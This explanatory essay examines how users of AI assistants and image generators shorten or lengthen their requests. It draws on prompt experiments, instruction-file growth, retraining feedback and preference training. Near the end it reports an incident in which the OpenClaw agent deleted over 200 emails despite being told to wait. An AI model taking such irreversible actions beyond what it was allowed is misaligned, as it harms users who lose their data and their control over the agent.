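Models' ability to follow a short description is probably not the main obstacle. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi in which models played the game with images. The models already did nearly as well as people as listeners, but they did much worse as speakers because they struggled to shorten their descriptions.

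Most of the later research has been about this second problem. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* made models better at forming conventions by training them on examples from natural human conversations rather than on the game itself. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models on the game, taking into account both whether the listener understood and how many words it took. Without special training, the problem seems to persist. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents running on GPT-5 succeeded at the task but shortened their descriptions only a little on the second mention, by which point people had already shortened theirs. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), models shortened their descriptions when a prompt forcefully told them to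 use few words, but not when it asked them less directly to be concise and informative.

A wordy assistant has an advantage over a human partner who just says "okay." If a user asks for "the usual flight" and the assistant writes out the airports, time, fare and refund terms it has in mind, the user can catch a mistake before the assistant books anything.

An assistant's memory is less dependable than a human partner's in the game. Within one conversation, an assistant can generally refer back to what the user wrote earlier. In a new conversation, it has only its standing instructions, including whatever it has stored about the user. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* used GPT-5 because its programming interface could preserve the full history of text and images between rounds, which the paper calls "a non-trivial requirement". Human partners remember earlier rounds without such support.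 An assistant could therefore understand "the usual flight" on Monday but not on Thursday, because the user had opened a new conversation. If it stored old requests without the resulting bookings, it would be in much the same position as the student who heard the descriptions but never saw the figures.

The user also may not notice when their partner changes. Directors in the experiment could see that a new person had sat down, and they immediately said more. But a company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name or appearance. After one GPT-4o update, for example, the model was less likely to produce skimmable text unprompted. A user who doesn't know about the change has no reason to go back to longer requests, even though the new model may interpret the short ones differently.

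A wrong guess is also easier to miss with an assistant, because users have to check for themselves. In the game, both players learn the right answer after every turn or round.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that when a listener lets a conversation continue, both sides normally take this to mean that the listener has understood. Listeners sometimes exploit this by pretending to follow, because asking a question would be awkward or because they expect the missing part to become clear later. AI agents also often carry on without asking, as the research agents tested by Wen and colleagues mostly did when a question lacked details. A user accustomed to human conversation could easily take this as evidence that their short request was clear enough, and write no more the next time.

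## Do users of AI systems write less when the system guesses well, and more when it fails?

In two large experiments with image generators, people with a better system wrote longer requests than people with a worse one. By contrast, a person describing tangrams to a human partner who keeps choosing correctly soon needs only a few words.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, the paper that proposed the effort formula, reports both experiments. In the first, in December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture from written descriptions alone. In the second, in the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary clients, such as a family-owned Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus another $8 if their best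 image ranked in the top 20%.

Jahani and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer and better DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before the generator received it. Participants didn't know which system they had or that anything might change their prompts.

People using DALL-E 3 without deliberate rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did when copying a picture, and 24.7% longer when designing a logo. In the copying task, the difference grew as they made more attempts. The extra words don't seem to have been padding, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the prompts with both generators.

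### What the longer prompts achieved

The researchers also ran each group's prompts on the other group's generator to find out whether the extra words helped. The table shows how much better the results were than DALL-E 2's with its own users' prompts.

| Who wrote the prompts | Which generator ran them | Gain when copying a picture | Gain when designing a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.748 |
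| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.808 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | not significant | not significant |

The two tasks used different scales. A computer measured how similar each copy was to the target. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chose the logo in each pair that better met the client's brief.

In the copying task, about half of the improvement came from the better generator and half from the changes people made to their prompts. In the logo task, about 93% came from the generator and about 7% from the prompts, and the prompts' share was small enough to be due to chance. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 didn't detectably help DALL-E 2 in either task, which suggests that detail helps only when the system can act on it.

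The figure of one half is imprecise. A calculation from its reported significance (*p* = 0.024) suggests that changed prompts could plausibly account for anywhere from about 6% to 90% of the improvement in copying. For logos, the same calculation gives a range from zero to about 16%. Better prompts probably did matter more for copying, but the experiments don't show how much more.

The longer prompts contradict the simple claim that people write less as AI improves. That claim is about AI that gets better at guessing, whereas DALL-E 3 seems to have helped mainly by following descriptions more faithfully. A generator can't guess much when the user is trying to copy a picture it has never seen. One target showed a woman with a face mask and a red basket of groceries. A participant asked for a stock photo of a woman with a basket of groceries "during the pandemic". The generator could reasonably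 infer the mask from this, but not the basket's color.

The better generator raised execution accuracy much more than guessing accuracy. Under the cost rule, this made more details worth stating, so the rule predicts longer prompts.

The logo task is harder to explain this way. The brief left most of the design open, and DALL-E 3 could produce a good logo from the shorter prompts people had written for DALL-E 2. Yet its users wrote about a quarter more. They may not have realized they could write less. Like the cautious traveller who always states a seat preference, they never saw what would have happened if they had left more out.

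Alternatively, the extra words may have expressed the participants' own tastes, which the scoring ignored because GPT-4.1 nano judged only whether a logo suited the client. The researchers tried using human judges on about 19,000 pairs of images, but the judges often disagreed with each other, and for several briefs they agreed no more than they would by chance. A person who wants a logo for their own business may get more out of a detailed prompt than these scores suggest.

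The experiments also required everyone to write at least ten prompts, so people could not stop early when the system worked well, which is one of the main ways a better system saves effort. If users of the better generator outside the experiment wrote prompts 24% longer but were satisfied after eight attempts instead of ten, they would write almost the same number of words in total. The bonus also gave participants more reason to keep adding detail than most people have when they want a picture.

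No participant switched from one generator to the other, so the experiments show only how people write when they first use a better or worse system. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year and developed a shorthand for prompting it might respond differently to an upgrade.

### When a system fills the gaps secretly

The version of DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting is a closer test of how users respond when a system fills in what they left out. GPT-4 typically added detail to a prompt or rephrased it before sending it to DALL-E 3, and participants saw the resulting picture but not the rewritten prompt.

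When users tried to copy an image, having GPT-4 rewrite their prompts made the results worse. They still did better than DALL-E 2 users, but by only 0.0069 on the similarity scale instead of 0.0164, so the rewriting removed 58% of the better generator's advantage. GPT-4 hadn't seen the target image, and the details it added often didn't belong in the picture. For logos, where many different details would work, rewriting made no significant difference.

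The April 2025 working paper, which covers only the copying task, found no significant difference in prompt length between DALL-E 3 users with and without deliberate GPT-4 rewriting of their prompts. If bad guesses make people spell things out, the users with rewriting should have written longer prompts. Both groups wrote significantly more than DALL-E 2 users.

This is some evidence against the feedback loop, but it isn't a strong test, because the researchers couldn't switch the rewriting off for the comparison group. They added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt alone, but it still changed 59% of the prompts, though usually by less. The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting.

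Participants also couldn't tell why a picture had gone wrong. If it included a bowl of fruit they hadn't asked for, GPT-4 might have added it, the image generator might have invented it, or the prompt might have been too vague. Only a vague prompt would be a clear reason to write more.

The rewriting also made the system worse at following instructions, because GPT-4 sometimes changed the meaning of what people had written. This gave people a reason to write less, which may have cancelled out any reason the bad guesses gave them to write more.

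### What a lucky picture does to the next prompt

An image generator produces a different picture each time it runs the same prompt, so some participants in a study by Jahani and colleagues got better pictures by chance. The researchers used this to study how people react to success. They generated many more pictures from each prompt and checked whether the one the participant had seen was better or worse than usual for that prompt.

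In the tangram study, directors might have lengthened a poor description whatever the result. This study avoids that problem because two people could write equally good prompts and get pictures of different quality by chance.

After a lucky picture, people wrote slightly longer prompts, by about 0.3 words for each standard deviation of luck. They also stayed closer to their previous wording and were more likely to include the whole previous prompt in the next one. The effect on length didn't last, as luck with the first picture made no detectable difference to the average length of later prompts.

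This is the opposite of what happened with tangrams, where descriptions shortened more after a correct choice. The difference is probably due to what success meant in each task. Choosing the right tangram finished the job, and the matcher would remember the description next time. With the image generator, even a lucky picture was an imperfect copy, and the generator kept no memory of earlier prompts. Shortening the prompt would have removed words that seemed to work, so people kept them and added more.

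When a prompt happened to produce a poor picture by chance, people were more likely to move away from what they had written. That was sometimes a mistake, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt or chance was responsible. Ordinary users of AI systems have the same difficulty when the system's answers vary. A traveller who gets one bad booking, for example, may add a rule to prevent something that would rarely have happened again.

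Rewording a prompt can still be a sensible response to a bad result. In the same experiment, people whose last attempt had gone badly tended to do better next time if they changed their prompt moderately than if they kept it nearly the same. People whose last attempt had gone well did best when they stayed close to their previous prompt. These are correlations, but they are another reason not to judge people's response to failure by word count alone.

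### Longer prompts on Midjourney

In a study of ordinary use, *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected public prompts to Midjourney, another image generator, from January to March 2023. They grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each made up of one person's attempts at one picture. Within a thread, prompts again tended to become longer, with more words per sentence.

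The researchers followed the same threads over ten attempts, so the trend comes from only the 645 threads that lasted that long, or 0.6% of the total. Most people stopped after one or two prompts, and the average thread contained 1.58. The sample leaves out people who got what they wanted straight away, so the result describes what persistent users do while they are still trying. It doesn't show whether a success makes them write less next time.

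Don-Yehiya and colleagues give two reasons why the prompts grew. First, people notice missing details when they see the picture. In one thread, a user changed "boy" to a young man of 18 and later added that he was typing on a laptop. Second, people learn which words the generator responds to. Midjourney users often add phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which describe little of the scene but are supposed to make the picture look better. These phrases became more common as threads went on, even after accounting for the longer prompts.

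Only the first kind of addition fills a gap in the request, while the second is more like learning to operate a machine. The study doesn't estimate how much each kind contributed to the extra length, but it finds evidence of both, so some of that length isn't specification.

Midjourney users could ask for a larger version of a picture, and doing so suggests that they liked it. They did this for 25% of prompts, which averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest. Longer prompts may have produced better pictures, but people who write more may also care more about keeping the result.

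In some threads, the prompts became shorter. These threads had started with long prompts, while the threads whose prompts grew had started with short ones, and both moved towards a similar length. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users were converging on a range that works well. However, the researchers sorted the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first. This would produce some of the pattern even if lengths varied at random, because a thread that happens to begin with an unusually long prompt is likely to end with a shorter one.

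### Why later messages in a chat can be short

Most AI assistants, unlike these image generators, let a user refer back to earlier messages. Our traveller might write 40 words about a flight to Boston and then add "and back on Sunday". The second message is much shorter, but the assistant doesn't have to guess the airport or the price limit, because both are still in the conversation.

Messages can get shorter as a chat goes on even if the user hasn't come to trust the assistant's guesses. The earlier messages already provide the context. People may also start with the main task and make small corrections later, which would keep the later messages short even if the assistant guessed badly. A fairer comparison would be between the opening messages of separate conversations about similar tasks, provided the assistant hadn't stored details from earlier conversations.

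The copying experiment shows how readily people rely on context. The researchers told participants that the generator wouldn't remember earlier prompts, but many still referred back to their first prompt in their second, and the pictures got worse with both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. By the third attempt, people had mostly stopped doing this, and the pictures improved again.

That sequence looks like the feedback loop happening over a couple of minutes. People tried shorter wording that depended on the system's memory, saw it fail, and went back to describing the whole picture. The failure was easy to learn from because it was obvious and immediate. An assistant that remembered only some earlier messages would be harder to learn about.

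### When failure doesn't lead to a longer request

People don't always respond to a bad result by adding detail. The DR Tulu study asked participants to keep revising until they were satisfied, but Midjourney users could leave whenever they liked.

Many Midjourney users apparently gave up without getting the picture they wanted. On average, a thread contained 0.4 prompts for which the user asked for a larger picture, so at least 60% of threads contained none. Some of those users may have been happy with the small version or only experimenting.

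Giving up after two or three failures can be reasonable. A user may decide that doing the task themselves would take less effort, as the people with the rarest tastes do in the model by Castro and colleagues. They may also stop adding detail because the assistant ignored the details they had already given.

Usage data is hard to interpret because some users give up. A short request followed by silence could mean that the assistant guessed everything correctly, or that the user decided it wasn't worth another try. Developers who look only at request length could mistake frustrated users who have given up for satisfied users who are writing less.

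### Instructions that accumulate

Some users respond to a failure by writing a rule for all future requests. Programmers who work with coding agents often keep these rules in a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads with each task. Because programmers also store the history of their projects, researchers can see when they added or removed each rule.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average over the file's lifetime, but a minority of files account for much of that growth. The median file grew by about 19%, and the number of instructions fell in 27% of the projects with more than one version of a file. The median file had 39 instructions in its latest version, and one in ten files had more than 130.

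People rarely remove instructions one at a time. Mass rewrites, edits that removed at least three-quarters of the file, accounted for 67% of the instructions removed. After a rewrite, the file typically started to grow again.

The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti thinks this is because people forget why it is there. A statistical model based on the alternative, that people delete bad instructions early and keep the useful ones, fitted the data worse. The person who wrote an instruction was also about a third more likely than other contributors to delete it, which fits the forgetting explanation.

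As long as "run the tests before you finish" stays in the file, nobody finds out whether the agent would now run them without being told. Deleting one instruction at a time doesn't fully answer this, because instructions can overlap. A traveller's file might say both "avoid early departures" and "nothing before ten". Removing either one would seem harmless, but removing both could lead to a six o'clock flight. Checking every combination of 39 instructions would mean testing about 550 billion versions of the file. A note explaining why each instruction exists would make it much easier to decide which to delete.

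Leaving an old instruction in place also takes no effort. A long file can make the agent less reliable, but a programmer is unlikely to trace a particular mistake to the file's length.

There is only weak evidence that this growth is a response to the agent's mistakes. Chakrabarti estimates that only 1.5% of instructions state the failure they are meant to fix, and the project histories don't include the conversations that preceded new instructions. A team may also add instructions because the project has grown, or because it wants to write down its conventions. In some projects, the agent may have edited the file instead of a person.

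Weak evidence suggests that people do learn from failures. Of the new instructions that closely resembled ones the file used to contain, 60% restored something that a mass rewrite had removed. The old problem may have returned and prompted someone to put the rule back, but the study identified these cases by similar wording and doesn't show that the problem came back.

In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti had AI models maintain the instructions, with little besides failures to guide them. Each model had to discover hidden requirements for a piece of writing, such as using a certain word exactly five times. When the writing missed a requirement, the model got only a vague complaint, for example that some wording had appeared the wrong number of times. It could then add or delete instructions for the next attempt.

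After 51 rounds, the models had written about three times as many instructions as they needed. When they could attach a private note to each instruction recording the failure that prompted it, they ended with almost exactly the number in the original task. They met 44% of the hidden requirements with or without notes, so the extra instructions didn't improve the results. More capable models accumulated more extra instructions. Over a shorter run without notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times the necessary number and Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times.

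This shows that reacting to failures can produce a growing list of rules and that notes can prevent it, but people may behave differently. The models couldn't ask questions or remember earlier rounds, whereas a programmer can often do both.

People also have good reason to be wary of deleting instructions they don't understand. In 11 real projects, Chakrabarti tested agents with the instruction file from before and after a mass rewrite, which removed about three-quarters of the instructions on average. Two AI judges found that the agents met 42.1% of the tested requirements with the old file and 37.5% with the new one. When an AI model edited the file using notes on the reason for each instruction, reconstructed from the project's history, it removed only 17% of the file, and agents then met 44.2% of the requirements.

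Standing instructions can make a user's requests shorter even while the user specifies more overall. Someone whose instruction file already lists their coding conventions can type "add a login page" and leave the agent little to guess. A researcher who saw only the typed request might conclude that the user had learned to trust the agent's guesses, when the user had stopped relying on them.

### Why the size of a prompt doesn't measure the user's effort

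Companies that run AI models can easily count how many tokens each model receives. A rise in that number doesn't necessarily mean that users are writing more, because most of the tokens in a request may not be text the user typed for it.

Suppose a user types 20 words in each message and the assistant replies with 200. The model generally receives the whole conversation so far each time it replies, so it receives 20 words for the first message and 900 for the fifth. Over five messages it receives 2,300 words, although the user has typed only 100. If the user wrote messages half as long, the total would fall by only 150 words, or less than 7%.

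Standing instructions have a similar effect. A file of 39 instructions of about 15 words each adds nearly 600 words to every request, so someone who wrote the file once can appear to write a long prompt every time. An agent that reads documents or searches the web adds still more text.

Attachments are more complicated, because they can specify what the user wants. If our traveller forwards a conference invitation and writes "get me there in time", they have specified the city, date and starting time with almost no typing. Counting every word of the invitation as the traveller's effort would be wrong, but the assistant doesn't have to guess the city.

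Jahani and colleagues avoided these problems by counting only the words that participants wrote. In the version with rewriting, GPT-4 wrote part of the text that reached the image generator, so the length of that text would have been a misleading measure of what people had done. Even a count of typed words is imperfect, because it leaves out the time people spend deciding what they want, and a short, precise phrase can take longer to think of than a long, vague one.

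The useful measure here is how many of the details that matter to the user appear in the request, an attachment or the standing instructions. Counting them requires knowing what the user wanted. The target picture showed this in the copying experiment, but logs of ordinary conversations usually don't, which is one reason data on length is much easier to collect than data on missing details.

### What chance decided and what people chose

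In the image experiments, chance determined which generator people used and whether they got an unusually good picture. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the better generator caused people to write longer prompts, and that getting an unusually good picture made their next prompt slightly longer. Both results apply to sessions of less than half an hour with a generator that kept no memory of earlier prompts.

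The growth seen on Midjourney and in the coding projects is only a correlation and could have other explanations, because people chose how long to keep trying on Midjourney and which instructions to keep in the coding projects. The only randomized comparison that came close to varying how well a system guessed was the one with hidden rewriting, which also changed how well the system followed instructions. That comparison showed no significant effect on how much people wrote.

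## What happens when the assistant learns from users who have learned to say less?

Developers can train an assistant on records of how people used earlier versions. But what those people left out depended on what they had found they could omit with those versions, so the same omission can mean different things at different times.

Suppose 10% of travellers need a refundable ticket, and the other 90% don't and never mention it. Out of 1,000 travellers, 100 have the need. If 90% of them say so, ten stay silent, along with the 900 who don't need one. A silent traveller then needs a refundable ticket with probability 10/910, or 1.1%. If only 20% of them say so, 80 stay silent and the probability is 80/980, or 8.2%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general gives

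*P*(need | silent) = *n*(1 − *s*) / (*n*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *n*),

where *n* is the share of users with the need and *s* is the share of those who state it.

An assistant that books a non-refundable ticket for every traveller who doesn't mention refunds is wrong about seven times as often in the second case, although its guess and what people want are the same in both. If nobody states the need for a refundable ticket, the probability that a given traveller needs one is 10%, the same as before the traveller wrote anything, so the omission provides no information. The accuracy of the assistant's guesses therefore depends partly on which users leave the detail out.

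Whether the assistant should guess or ask by default can also change. If answering a question takes the traveller one minute and fixing a wrong ticket takes 20, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 5%. The assistant should guess when users are explicit and ask when they are terse. If its developers tuned it on records from explicit users, it will keep guessing after users become terse.

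### Misjudging why a user said nothing

When a user leaves something out, an assistant can wrongly assume the omission was deliberate. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar mistake in robots that learn what people want by watching them.

In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If the person is trying to teach the robot, the choice is strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. If the person is just walking somewhere, the choice is weak evidence, because they might have taken the pavement even if the grass were allowed. The paper calls the teacher "pedagogic" and the ordinary walker "literal".

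Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share the same goal, a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher. The first robot infers too little from the person's behaviour, and the second infers too much. The proof starts with an ordinary walker and a robot that expects one. Replacing the walker with a teacher can't make the result worse, because the paper defines teaching as behaviour that serves this robot at least as well as ordinary walking does. Replacing the robot instead with one that expects teaching can't make the result better, because the original robot was already the best match for an ordinary walker.

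The refund example fits this pattern. If users are explicit but the assistant asks every silent traveller, as it should with terse users, it asks 910 questions that are of little or no use, which takes 910 minutes. If users are terse but the assistant guesses as though they were explicit, 80 people get the wrong ticket and lose 1,600 minutes in total. The time users spend typing is too small to change the comparison.

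Milli and Dragan also tested their result on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the robot had to infer which from a person's route. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others, the teachers, also earned a bonus for how well a learner did after seeing it. As predicted, the robot designed to learn from teachers did significantly worse with ordinary walkers than the robot designed to learn from ordinary walkers did with teachers.

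The robot that expected teaching also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Part of the shortfall arose because people's teaching didn't closely match the robot's model of it. Only 70% of those asked to teach behaved more like the model's teacher than like its ordinary walker.

These robots couldn't ask questions, and a route through a grid is very different from a written request. Still, the result is a reason for an assistant to infer little from an omission when it doesn't know the user's habits.

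Recent language models don't reliably adjust to such habits. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had three models build structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, who each left out a colour or number in 12 of their 20 instructions. Copying the previous structure always filled the gap correctly for one speaker, but was wrong eight times out of 12 for the other. A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and asking a question lost five.

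Once a model has learned the difference, it should guess for the reliable speaker, which earns ten points instead of five. For the unreliable speaker, guessing loses an average of 3.3 points while asking earns five. None of the models came close to this strategy:

| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
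| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave lower confidence ratings to the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions, so they had detected some of the difference between the speakers but had not acted on it. In a version of the game, people who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of instructions from the unreliable speaker and 27.5% from the reliable one, even though nobody answered them. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

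### Training on data that the last model helped to create

Even if an assistant doesn't adjust during a conversation, its developers can still adjust it by training it on newer conversations. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem this creates. A prediction is *performative* when it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model then learns from defaults that the previous one helped to cause.

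A *stable point* is a model that fits the data people produce while it is in use, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. A forecaster who learns from the first results predicts 70%, which raises the real chance to 74%. Predicting 74% raises it to 74.8%, and the forecast and the real chance soon converge on a stable point of 75%.

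But a stable point may not be the best one. By the usual measure, squared error, a forecast of about 83% would do slightly better in this example. That forecast is too high, since the coin would then land heads only about 77% of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable. Retraining never reaches it, because each new model is fitted to the results of the last forecast, without accounting for how its own forecast will change those results.

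Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data, along with some conditions on how the model measures error. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends this to models with a strong influence, and names chatbots and AI assistants among the cases where people respond to predictions. In his basic model, the average outcome is

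*αf*\* + *βh*,

where *f*\* is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, *h* is the current model's prediction, and *α* and *β* are the strengths of the two influences. Retraining can then recover the pattern of the stable signal even when *β* is much larger than *α*, as long as the training includes a strong enough penalty on large predictions.

For an assistant, the stable signal would be what users want regardless of what it does. The theorem helps only if the data still contain that signal. If travellers stop asking for refundable tickets and don't complain about the tickets they get, the booking records may show little about what they wanted.

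Shorter messages can also make language harder to learn. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, trained simulated listeners to pick out coloured shapes from one- or two-word descriptions. Some learned from a terse speaker who relied on the listener to work out what a short description meant, and others from a more explicit speaker. Simple listeners, which did not consider why the speaker had chosen those words, were right 79.1% of the time after learning from the terse speaker and 80.7% after learning from the explicit one. Listeners that did consider this were right 83.2% and 84.8% of the time. All the listeners were tested with the explicit speaker, which may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of training. In further simulations, a listener that modelled the terse speaker's reasoning did as well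 as a simple listener with an explicit teacher.

### Two habits that can each sustain themselves

An assistant and its users can settle into more than one convention about what users need to say. Suppose 100 people are booking two-week trips and 80 of them want a checked bag. If the assistant adds a bag only on request, nearly everyone who wants one will ask. If it adds a bag unless told otherwise, only the people who don't want one have a reason to mention it.

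Suppose 76 of the 80 ask for a bag in the first arrangement. That leaves 24 silent travellers, of whom 20 don't want one. In the second, suppose 15 of the 20 who don't want a bag say so. That leaves 85 silent travellers, of whom 80 do want one. The table shows how often each assistant would be right about the silent travellers.

| Users' habit | Assistant adds a bag only on request | Assistant adds a bag unless told otherwise |
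|---|---|---|
| Explicit: mention a bag if they want one | 83% | 17% |
| Terse: mention a bag only if they don't want one | 6% | 94% |

Both arrangements are stable. Users who spell out what they want get better results from the assistant that does only what they ask, so they have a reason to keep spelling things out. Terse users get better results from the one that guesses, and its good guesses give them a reason to stay terse.

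A developer who tested the other default on existing records would see accuracy fall sharply and would probably reject it, but the test couldn't show what would happen after users adapted. In this example, terse users are better off overall. Only 15 people have to mention bags instead of 76, and the number of mistakes is about the same (five instead of four) because trip length predicts the bag so well. If a detail were harder to guess, users might be better off spelling it out, and developers with terse users might never discover this.

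I chose these numbers to show how there can be two stable points. Hardt's basic model generally has only one because its predictions respond smoothly and in proportion to the data, while this assistant either adds a bag or doesn't.

Castro and colleagues model a different outcome, in which retraining gradually makes everyone's results more alike. They assume that each new assistant treats finished work from the previous round as a record of what people want. But users had settled for results closer to the average than they wanted, to save effort. The new assistant therefore underestimates how much people differ, and those with uncommon tastes have to work harder to steer it. If everyone uses the assistant and tastes vary only within fixed limits, all the results eventually become identical. People who opt out of using AI put some variety back into the training data.

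### Does training reward guessing?

In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same message, and developers train the assistant to produce replies like the preferred one. If a judge sees only those two replies, a complete answer has an advantage over a question. Suppose a guess gives 70% of judges what they want, and each judge prefers a reply that does so. The guess wins 70% of the comparisons, even if the question would have led to a good result for everyone one message later.

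Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models do things that establish a shared understanding, such as asking what someone means or acknowledging what they have said. Models did these things less often than people, and training on preference data reduced them further. Developers have since changed both their models and their training methods, so the results may not apply to current models.

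Training can avoid this bias by judging replies on what happens later in the conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) based its preference labels on what happened after the user's next message. These labels worked better than standard ones on question answering, and they could also teach models when a clarifying question was worth asking. *CollabLLM* (2025) likewise rewards a reply for its effect on later turns.

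However, an assistant that looks further ahead within one conversation can still encourage users to write less in the next. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trained a model to predict the user's response and fix likely problems before the user raised them. Adding this prediction cut the amount users had to write after their opening request by 7% on coding tasks and 18% on writing tasks, while task scores rose. But users may also learn to put less in their opening requests, and a reward for the current conversation won't account for any harm that does in later ones.

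The assistant's questions and proposals can also shape what users ask for. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) compared two settings in 288 runs with simulated users. The assistant directly contributed to 24.5% of the task's requirements when it could act without sending a message first, and to 42.9% when it had to send a message before each action. A later model trained on such conversations would learn partly from wishes an earlier model had suggested.

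### Changes in real conversations

People's requests to ChatGPT seem to have become less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users shared publicly. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user who doesn't name the action might, for example, paste an essay without saying whether to edit it or comment on it.

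Some of that drop came from follow-up messages, which can rely on what the user has already said. Among opening messages alone, the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić think users have come to expect the system to work out more for itself. But ChatGPT gained many new users between those years, and the study can't show whether individuals changed their habits. The conversations people share may also be unusual, and a request can specify other things besides an action.

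*Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 participants who asked language models for advice every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, so a developer can't assume that users will keep behaving the same way just because the assistant hasn't changed.

Studies in which both sides adapt are less common. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found seven that examined mutual adaptation, including some on robots and group discussions. Almost none of the 50 measured whether people and AI systems get better results together as they adapt to each other.

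## What goes wrong when short requests outrun the assistant's accuracy?

Our traveller stopped naming the airport after a run of correct guesses about seats and other small matters raised their estimate of the assistant's accuracy to 0.929. Suppose the assistant actually picks the right airport only 80% of the time. Stating the airport still takes half a minute, a wrong one still loses the traveller 20 minutes, and execution accuracy is still 0.95. The traveller then loses an average of 1.5 minutes by naming the airport and 4 minutes by leaving it out, so the short request loses them an extra 2.5 minutes on average.

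By their own estimate, the traveller was saving about four seconds. Their decision depends on perceived accuracy, but the loss depends on the real guessing accuracy. If we call that *a*, a user who leaves a detail out loses

(*e* − *a*)*L* − *c*

per request, compared with stating it. Users can become overconfident because they generalize from easy details, because they miss some of the mistakes, because the model changes, or because they start to hand over larger tasks.

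### Trust carried from small tasks to large ones

If the assistant guessed right 80% of the time on every detail, about 7% of travellers would see 12 correct guesses in a row. But seats may be much easier to guess than airports. If the assistant gets seats right 98% of the time, 78% of travellers will see 12 correct seat guesses in a row, and they will stop naming the airport without ever having seen the assistant guess one.

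This kind of overconfidence doesn't last long when the mistake is easy to see. If the assistant gets one airport in five wrong, the first bad booking comes on average at the fifth attempt, and the traveller goes back to naming the airport after losing about 12 minutes in total. But the assistant still guesses seats correctly, and a dozen or fewer further successes can make the traveller overconfident again.

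An incident in February 2026 began with trust of this kind, although the user hadn't left anything out. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to manage email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. She then connected it to her larger, real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, as TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports. Yue wrote in a post on 23 February, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

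Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains how the agent lost Yue's instruction to wait. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier text. Here the compression dropped her instruction. Yue had stated the detail, so this was a failure of execution accuracy. But from then on, the agent was working from a request without that instruction, and she had no reason to think it was missing.

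The test inbox may have been too small to trigger the compression. If so, Yue could learn little from weeks of success about whether the assistant would retain an instruction through a longer job. These accounts all rest on her own posts. One incident can't show how often people extend trust in this way, but it does suggest that professional knowledge of AI safety doesn't always prevent it.

### Mistakes that look like successes

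A *silent error* is a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice and will probably count as a success. For example, a traveller who loses 20 minutes going to the more distant airport may assume that no flight left from the nearer one.

Suppose the traveller has stopped naming the airport and notices a share *d* of the wrong guesses. The share of guesses that seem right to them is then

1 − *d*(1 − *a*),

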